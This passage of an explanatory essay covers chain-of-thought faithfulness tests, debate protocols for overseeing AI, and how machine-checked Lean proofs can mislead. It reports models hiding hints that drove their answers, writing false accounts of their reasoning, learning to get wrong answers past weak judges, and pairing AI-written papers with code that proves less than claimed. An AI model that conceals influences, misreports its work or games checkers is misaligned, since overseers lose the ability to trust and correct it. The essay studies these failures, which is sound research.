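The same study found that when reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to earn rewards, they mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the outcome, so the models omitted the hints without a penalty on their reasoning like the one in Google's training run.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Five hints presented the answer as a Stanford professor's opinion, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, part of the question's metadata, what an automatic grader expected, or the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. Together these hints changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and was only weakly related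 to model size.

DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly double its earlier score. Young suggests the score rose because the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A score like 25% or 39% therefore depends as much on the test as on the model.

Young also graded the same reasoning a second way. A program first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three language models then judged the chains without a match.

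| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

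The professor hint has the second-lowest score in one column and the highest in the other. A model might note that the professor favours B, say it will work the problem out independently, and then argue for B on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which is closer to what faithfulness means but harder to judge.

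Readers often see only the final answer, which leaves out even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4% of cases, the chain of thought contained words related to the hint but the final answer did not. Both contained such words in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. A short answer naturally omits most of the reasoning behind it, so this is not necessarily concealment, although the paper's title makes it sound that way. Still, someone who reads only the answer would usually not find out about the hint.

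Experiments with wrong hints are cleaner, but their results may not hold when the hint is right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. With a helpful hint, as with the neighbour's 408, the answer is right and the working looks fine, so a reader has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

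### Leaving something out or making something up

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Suppose one pupil works out 17 × 24 as 398, notices a neighbour's 408, redoes the multiplication and finds the mistake. The pupil's written working leaves out the neighbour but describes a calculation the pupil did. Another pupil copies 408 and invents the working. A hint test would count both explanations as unfaithful because neither mentions the neighbour, although only the second pupil's working was made up.

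If a model leaves out a hint only because a short explanation can't include everything, then more attempts should produce some explanations that include it. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this happened for nearly 90% of questions with 16 chains. For two small Llama models, it stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares beside the answers, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

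The 90% figure is less reassuring than it seems. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The model can evidently produce the fuller explanation, but someone reading a single chain would usually see no mention of the hint.

A teacher who only wants to know whether the first pupil can multiply can ignore the omission. A similar omission by an AI system would matter to the people monitoring it, because they often need to know what influenced an answer.

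### Changing the written steps

Editing tests check whether a model uses what it has written. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and an experimenter changes the 68 to 78 before letting it continue. If the model answers 418, it used the altered step. If it still answers 408, it may have noticed the error or may have already settled on 408. Young describes early work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it. The effect on Claude models' answers varied considerably from task to task. Du and colleagues used a related method, restarting a model from different points in its reasoning to find out which steps mattered.

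Zaman and Srivastava applied two such tests to chains that had failed the hint test. In the first, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their experiments and 60% in one. In the second, they trained the model to forget one step at a time, then asked the question again without any written reasoning. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model relied on what that step expressed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained such a step.

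They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a hint favours option B.

| Question shown | Reasoning supplied | Chance of answering B |
|---|---|---|
| without the hint | written without the hint | 10% |
| with the hint | written without the hint | 30% |
| without the hint | written with the hint | 45% |

The direct effect is the 20-percentage-point rise in the chance of B when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the 35-point rise when the hint is removed but the reasoning it led to is kept. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. They conclude that such reasoning is not purely an excuse made up afterwards.

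That is right, but an invented argument could pass the same test. If a model takes B from the hint and then writes an argument for B, anyone who reads that argument without the hint, including the model, may find B more likely. The test therefore shows that the text influences the answer, but not that the text accurately describes where the answer came from.

Another weakness is that the model they used to decide whether a chain mentioned the hint recognised only 31% of the chains that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the editing and forgetting tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

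*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of unfaithful reasoning. First, a model may settle on an answer and then justify it, which hint tests can reveal. Second, it may need the extra computation that writing allows while the words describe something else, which editing tests look for. Third, its exact wording may carry information that a reader would miss, so rewording the text should lower the model's accuracy. Because no single test detects all three, Davies and Bearman want developers to report a set of tests for every major model.

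As of October 2026, two of the three leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published some results on faithfulness, but they measured it differently. The third, Google DeepMind, did not report it systematically in its safety reports. Anthropic's internal tests still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models, while OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra was less faithful than an earlier model in some situations.

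### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic looked inside a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it added 36 and 59. The tool it used breaks the network's activity into "features", which respond to recognisable things such as numbers near 60 or numbers ending in 9, and estimates how they affect one another. Two paths ran in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
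- The other worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5, much as a person might recall the answer from a memorised table.

The candidates that end in 5 are 85, 95, 105 and so on, and 95 is the closest to 92. The method is sound as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

When asked how it got 95 for 36 + 59, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This explanation is intuitive because almost everyone learns to add that way at school. It also has no gap as a proof that 36 + 59 = 95, and a proof assistant would accept a formal version of it. But the tracing found no sign that the model had carried anything, so the explanation appears to be false as a report of what the model did.

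Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but separately had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally. On that view, the model had no true account to hide, because nothing in its training had taught it to describe its own method.

The example supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. The model wrote its explanation after giving a one-word answer, so the explanation was not a chain of thought that helped it reach the answer. Also, "how did you get that?" can mean "how does one get that?", just as people in the study of zips and can openers may have taken "how does this work?" to mean "how do I use it?"

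In another example, the chain of thought itself was misleading. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it couldn't do unaided, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Tracing showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then writing 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the reasoning led to that one instead. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

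A reader with a calculator could catch the false cosine (the correct value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians), but not the false account of the addition.

A false explanation can still help predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict its behaviour. They helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they reduced the number of wrong predictions by about a third.

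The explanation about carrying the 1 would do very well on a test like this, because carrying gives the right answer to every sum and Claude usually does too. An explanation that leaves out a decisive hint would do worse, because readers couldn't tell from it that the answer will change when the hint is removed. For many purposes, leaving out the hint is the more important failure.

### Convincing pictures of networks

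The account of the two paths comes from a diagram that researchers drew with an imperfect tool, so it could be wrong too. Such tools have produced appealing but mistaken explanations of networks before.

Some of the oldest tools for explaining a model's output mark the parts of the input that seem to matter most, producing what is called a saliency map when the input is an image. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, which destroys what a network has learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, apparently because they mostly picked out the edges of objects in the image. These methods would neatly outline a bird even for a network that couldn't recognise anything, although the outline suggests that the network recognised the bird.

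In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. Researchers often infer what a neuron does from the sentences that activate it most strongly. For a single neuron, these sentences could share one clear theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another. Someone who looked at only the first collection would have a tidy explanation that was wrong or incomplete, much like someone who checks four cases and assumes the pattern continues.

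Newer tools also have known limits. Sun explains that highlighting individual words can't show how they work together. If a claim and a piece of evidence both mention someone called Rodney, a model may rely on the match, but highlighting scores each mention separately. Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing tool captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tool rather than the model. In 2025, understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

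Anthropic's account of addition has support that the old saliency maps lacked, because the researchers changed the features and observed the effect. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also helps the model complete citations. For volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, the model adds 36 to 1959 and predicts the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction became 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is good evidence for the path they found. The claim that the model didn't carry the 1 is less secure, because it rests on the researchers not seeing a carry step, and their tool misses a lot.

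*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a different account of addition. It reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add by rotating around it. A simplified version is a dial with ten marks, 36 degrees apart. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, and the mark at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 15.

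These researchers also tested their account by intervening in the networks. The two accounts concern different models, so both may be right. A network could even use a rotation to implement something that looks like a memorised table. But a successful intervention shows only that part of a network matters in roughly the way someone has described. The description may still be incomplete, and other descriptions may also fit.

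### Reasoning that a model needs

Hint tests may exaggerate how unfaithful reasoning is in ordinary use. The hint supplies the answer, so the model doesn't have to work anything out, and its written reasoning can be just a justification for that answer. A hard problem can require the model to work through written steps. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can get only so far in a single step of computation. To go further, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in, as a person might with pencil and paper. If a later step depends on that result, the model can't simply write something unrelated in its place.

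The title of a paper by Emmons and colleagues sums up their finding: "When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors". *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, and that the most advanced models it tested were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Anthropic found that chains which left out a hint were longer, but the two findings about length are compatible because a monitor may learn a lot from a long chain that still omits something. Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across 12 models.

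Reasoning can be necessary for the answer and still be incomplete. A model has to write down intermediate results it can't otherwise keep track of, but it can use a hint without writing anything down. Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions with no planted hints. The hint experiments show that a plausible chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer, but they can't show how often this happens in everyday use, where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

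The argument from necessity also depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect.

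## Theory: when a convincing argument guarantees a true conclusion

A person may be able to check that a model's answer is right without knowing how the model reached it. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can do this when a much more powerful prover supplies the argument and may be lying. Their guarantees hold against every argument the prover could give, but only under conditions that are seldom met when someone just reads an argument.

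### Certificates and random questions

The simplest method is a short certificate. Finding out by hand whether 8,633 is prime takes a lot of trial division. But if a prover states that 8,633 = 89 × 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm that it isn't prime. The checker doesn't need to trust the prover or know how they found the factors. This works because the claim is precise and the evidence is quick to test.

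Many claims have no known short certificate. Interactive proofs, introduced in 1985, let the checker ask the prover random questions instead. Suppose the checker is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical, and the prover claims that they are different colours. The checker holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but has to guess if they are the same, and is then right half the time. A lying prover therefore has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of passing ten rounds and about a one in a million chance of passing twenty.

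The checker becomes almost certain of something they can't see, although the prover never gives a reason for it. The test depends on the checker deciding at random whether to swap the balls. If the checker swapped them every second time, a lying prover could learn the pattern and pass every round.

Interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the claim must describe a computation whose rules the checker knows. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the classical methods do not carry over to computations that consult a "black box", such as a person's judgement of whether each passage of a contract is acceptable.

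### Adding an opponent

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to extend the idea to human judgement. Two systems, Alice and Bob, answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that each system would expose the other's errors until the judge only had to settle one small disagreement.

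Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and she claims 11 below 32 and 8 from 32 to 63. The upper half contains 7, so Bob disputes that count. Alice then splits the upper half in the same way. After six halvings they disagree about a single number, perhaps whether 63 is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count that was split, and that 63 = 7 × 9. Twenty halvings are enough for a range of a million numbers.

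Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a debate of this general kind can settle any problem in PSPACE, even though the judge can do only quick calculations. Chen and colleagues note that this result, unlike the one for interactive proofs, still holds when the computation consults a black box. The judge sees only a tiny part of the full argument, and that part is informative only because Bob, the opponent, steered the debate towards the lie.

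Bob must therefore know where the lie is. The theorem ensures this by assuming that both players have unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has. For real systems, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. Chen and colleagues add that the two systems need equal abilities and that one must be truthful. The judge must also answer the last small question correctly, and Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever fits their existing views.

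*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes some of these assumptions. It designs debates that an honest player with realistic computing power can win, even against an opponent with far more. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, which loses much of the appeal of a short debate.

### Errors that neither side can find

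*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, mostly about physics questions that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes as simple but counterintuitive. Barnes and Christiano found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To counter this, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued.

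They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which each step looks sound but at least one is false, and neither side can easily find out which. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can't show the judge where the argument fails.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Quick tests show it isn't prime but don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X either, so it must be prime. An honest opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could use that ability to factor the number. The halving strategy that exposed Alice's false count fails here because Bob doesn't know which half to dispute.

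A judge might learn to recognise this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one of these physics arguments, a debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assume this claim, then defend it with another chosen in the same way. If the original answer is wrong, they soon have many plausible false claims to argue from, without needing to know which ones are false.

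Distrusting long arguments doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest opponent can insist that a correct argument has an error somewhere. The judge sees much the same thing when the argument really is flawed. Simpson's dispute with Kapranov and Voevodsky stayed unresolved for years partly for this reason, although nobody had hidden the false step on purpose.

### How much a spot check finds

If nobody knows where the error is, a judge can check steps at random. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. A judge who checks 100 different steps has a 1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 9,500 to have a 95% chance. Random checks work much better when there are many errors.

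| False steps among 10,000 | Chance that 100 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.6% |
| 500 | 99.4% |

If the judge started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the argument contained one false step, finding 100 sound steps in a row should lower that estimate only to 49.7%.

A proof assistant checks all 10,000 steps and always rejects the false one, unless its kernel has a bug. This method is reliable because the argument is fully expanded into steps, and it requires no opponent or luck. Barnes and Christiano observe that anyone able to check that many steps can skip the debate, have both sides write out their entire arguments, and run a checker over them. Their checker, however, would be a model trained to imitate a person, so it would lack a kernel's guarantee. Even a careful person who wrongly objected to only one sound step in 1,000 would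 raise about ten false alarms.

Computer scientists can also rewrite a formal proof, in which every step is written out, so that any error spreads through much of the text and a few random checks can catch it with high probability. The result is called a probabilistically checkable proof. The method needs a formal proof to start from, so it can't check an argument that exists only in prose.

### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

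*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds to the problem by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim for which she thinks his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and she earns more when the errors are larger.

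Suppose Alice's argument needs ten smaller claims to be true, and both players know that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob can rate each claim 90% likely to be true while rating the conclusion as certainly false. These estimates are consistent with each other, and Alice can't point to one that is badly wrong. If neither player can find the flaw, Bob wins, whereas Alice would usually have won in the original debate.

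However, a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten claims are true. Each estimate would be only 10 percentage points too low, so an honest Alice would earn little by correcting him, even though his verdict on the conclusion would be completely wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. When all ten claims are necessary, ρ is 10. When the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

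The main theorem has two parts, where d is the number of levels into which Alice breaks the argument:

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is stable, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average earnings to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs somewhat more computation than Alice, but not an unlimited amount.

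With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice has an expected score of at least 1/256. If she is right on only 60% of questions, Bob can limit her expected score to 0.6/256 plus a small amount that he can reduce with more computation. Lying therefore lowers her score on average. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument can lead the judge to reject a true claim but doesn't help a dishonest Alice.

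This method works poorly for mathematical proofs, since a single false step can invalidate a proof. Suppose Alice breaks a proof of 10,000 steps into ten parts, each part into ten more, and so on for four levels. Then ρ is 10, and training would need on the order of 10,000 debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and use debate only for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

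Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims at each level, so each level can have only a few claims. The guarantee also applies to Alice's average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one.

An earlier version of the paper also had a flaw of the kind it was meant to address. Its main theorem was wrong because of its definition of stability. Three of the current authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and corrected the definition.

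### Which arguments can survive an error

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method and strengthens its guarantee. Alice again breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure.

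Suppose Alice argues that a majority of 99 papers support a statistical assumption by claiming that 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of those 66 papers at random exposes her with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If she claims that only 50 papers support the assumption, she may be wrong about just one, and the chance falls to 2%. Bob can object that this second argument is too sensitive to a single error.

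If each check has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false claim and there are three levels, one debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64. Running 300 debates would miss it less than 1% of the time, even though the full argument could contain 99³ (about 970,000) questions for the judge. This result depends mostly on randomness and on an argument that can survive a few errors. Bob needs to understand the argument's structure, but he doesn't need to know which paper Alice is wrong about. The guarantee also applies to each question, not just on average.

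Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. An argument that needs every step to be true has the worst possible sensitivity, so better debate rules won't let a judge verify it with only a few spot checks. Chen and colleagues found a similar limit for methods without a second debater. Their methods let a checker test a few human judgements at random when the result would still hold if some were wrong, but they cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation. A formal checker avoids the limit because it has explicit rules that it can feasibly apply to every step.

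### Debates with fallible judges

All of these theorems treat the judge's final answers as correct, but real judges make mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one, did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Having an opponent evidently helped, but people were still wrong about 42% of the time after reading a debate, far more often than the theorems assume.

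Debate helped some AI judges but not others. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, but most weaker models did not benefit in the way people did. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic helped in three of five pairings of models on programming and logic problems. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

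An opponent can also learn to mislead the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems for a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. But this worked only after the experimenters limited the length of the critiques. In earlier runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length.

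These failures can happen even if an honest strategy would win, because training may not find that strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing AI systems through debate should centre on learning.

### Why feeling convinced is not a check

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how much a person can conclude from questioning a single model. They give each check a number q, the highest probability that a false claim passes it, whatever the model writes. Evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q. The person accepts the claim only when the evidence reaches 20, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%. In the example with the two balls, q is 1/2, so five passes are enough (2⁵ = 32).

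The method also allows for human mistakes. If the person carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, q rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and they need six passes. But they might reject a true claim in any round, so the guaranteed chance of accepting it falls to 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Adding checks therefore protects better against false claims but gives the person more chances to reject a true one.

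Questions that only ask the model to clarify something have q = 1, so they add no evidence, though the answers can help the person decide what to check next. Feeling convinced adds no evidence either, because nobody can name a probability below 1 that limits how often false arguments will produce that feeling. Measuring how often the feeling has misled people doesn't provide that limit, since the arguments can change. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, for example, accepted far more wrong answers after the model had been trained for approval. With the two balls, by contrast, no amount of training can help a lying prover guess a fair coin toss more than half the time.

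## The record of machine-checked proofs: what a check can miss

A kernel that works correctly rejects a false step however fluent the writing is, so a formal proof avoids the main danger of arguments that merely sound right. But people can still draw the wrong conclusion when they hear that a computer has checked a proof, because it may have checked a different statement from the one they have in mind, or the checker may have a fault.

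Both problems became more pressing in 2026, when AI systems began to write formal proofs faster than anyone could read them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work and some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written in 11 days.

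Lean's manual recommends stricter checks for "malicious" proofs than for "honest" ones. A malicious proof tricks users or exploits faults in the system, while an honest one may contain mistakes but its author wants it to be valid. The manual counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is sensible even if the model does not intend to deceive. If training rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, exploiting a fault in Lean earns the same reward as proving the theorem.

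In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard explained how to interpret the claim that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking four questions about the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that it is supposed to express?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors?
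3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of the work of answering the last three. The first needs someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

### Getting the statement wrong

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard shows how easily someone could get this wrong in Lean. Here is an adapted form of his faulty version, followed by a correct one:

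```
def FermatFaulty : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

def FermatCorrect : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This makes the first version false, because setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still accepts it as a definition, since a false statement is still meaningful, but would reject any attempted proof.

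Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to write the proof. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake in stating Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For an even number n and primes p and q, the altered version in effect requires p + q − n to be 0, rather than p + q to equal n. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 counts as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the requirement for 20.

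The pair 3 and 3 satisfies the altered statement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true. But an exact calculation covering 999,998 even numbers found that only one of them, 6, equalled the sum of 3 and 3.

An expert could spot either mistake by reading a line or two, but other statements depend on far more code. Specialists have carefully checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but research often requires definitions that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

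Buzzard also describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library determine what the theorem's formal statement means. These lines include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

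He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and unprovable. But this reasoning covers only mistakes that make a theorem false, like the one in Fermat's Last Theorem. If a faulty definition of "simple" excluded most of the groups the theorem is about, the proof would become easier, as happened with Goldbach's conjecture.

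### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. According to *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), they claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Buzzard found that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three of those without any because of a sign error, the kind of slip that formalisation catches.

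Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38 (13%) for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it published the papers before some of the formal proofs were finished. Still, a reader who sees a striking theorem next to a link to working Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the theorem. For many of the remaining papers, nobody had systematically asked all four questions by mid-November, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

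A much smaller audit also found the formal proofs more reliable than the descriptions people would read. *The Footprint Moved*, by the website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages, which AI agents write. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove. The agents also did the rereading, so they may have missed other such statements.

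### When the paper and the code give different proofs

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Suppose an AI system has to formalise the faulty argument that infers from four cases that n(n + 1) is always even. It could supply the missing premise itself, and Lean would accept the result. The theorem would be beyond reasonable doubt, but the written argument would still have its gap.

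Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, give several examples of written proofs that don't match their Lean versions. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions can blow up, meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. The paper shows that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. Someone who studies the written argument therefore can't assume that Lean has checked each of its steps, although the mismatch alone is no reason to doubt a theorem whose formal statement is correct.

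They also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. In a precise sense, the task is harder than the halting problem, predicting whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't prevent a careful person from translating a particular paper correctly.

### Finding out what the code proves

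Anyone can compile a short Lean file in seconds, but when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. He also runs such code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unknown code could in theory delete his files.

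Code that compiles may still not prove the theorem it displays. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or redefine a familiar symbol so that a line resembling Fermat's Last Theorem means something else.

Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator to guard against redefined symbols. Someone writes the intended statement in a short separate file that uses only trusted definitions, and the tool checks whether the proof establishes exactly that statement. Readers then need to understand only the short file, even if the proof has millions of lines.

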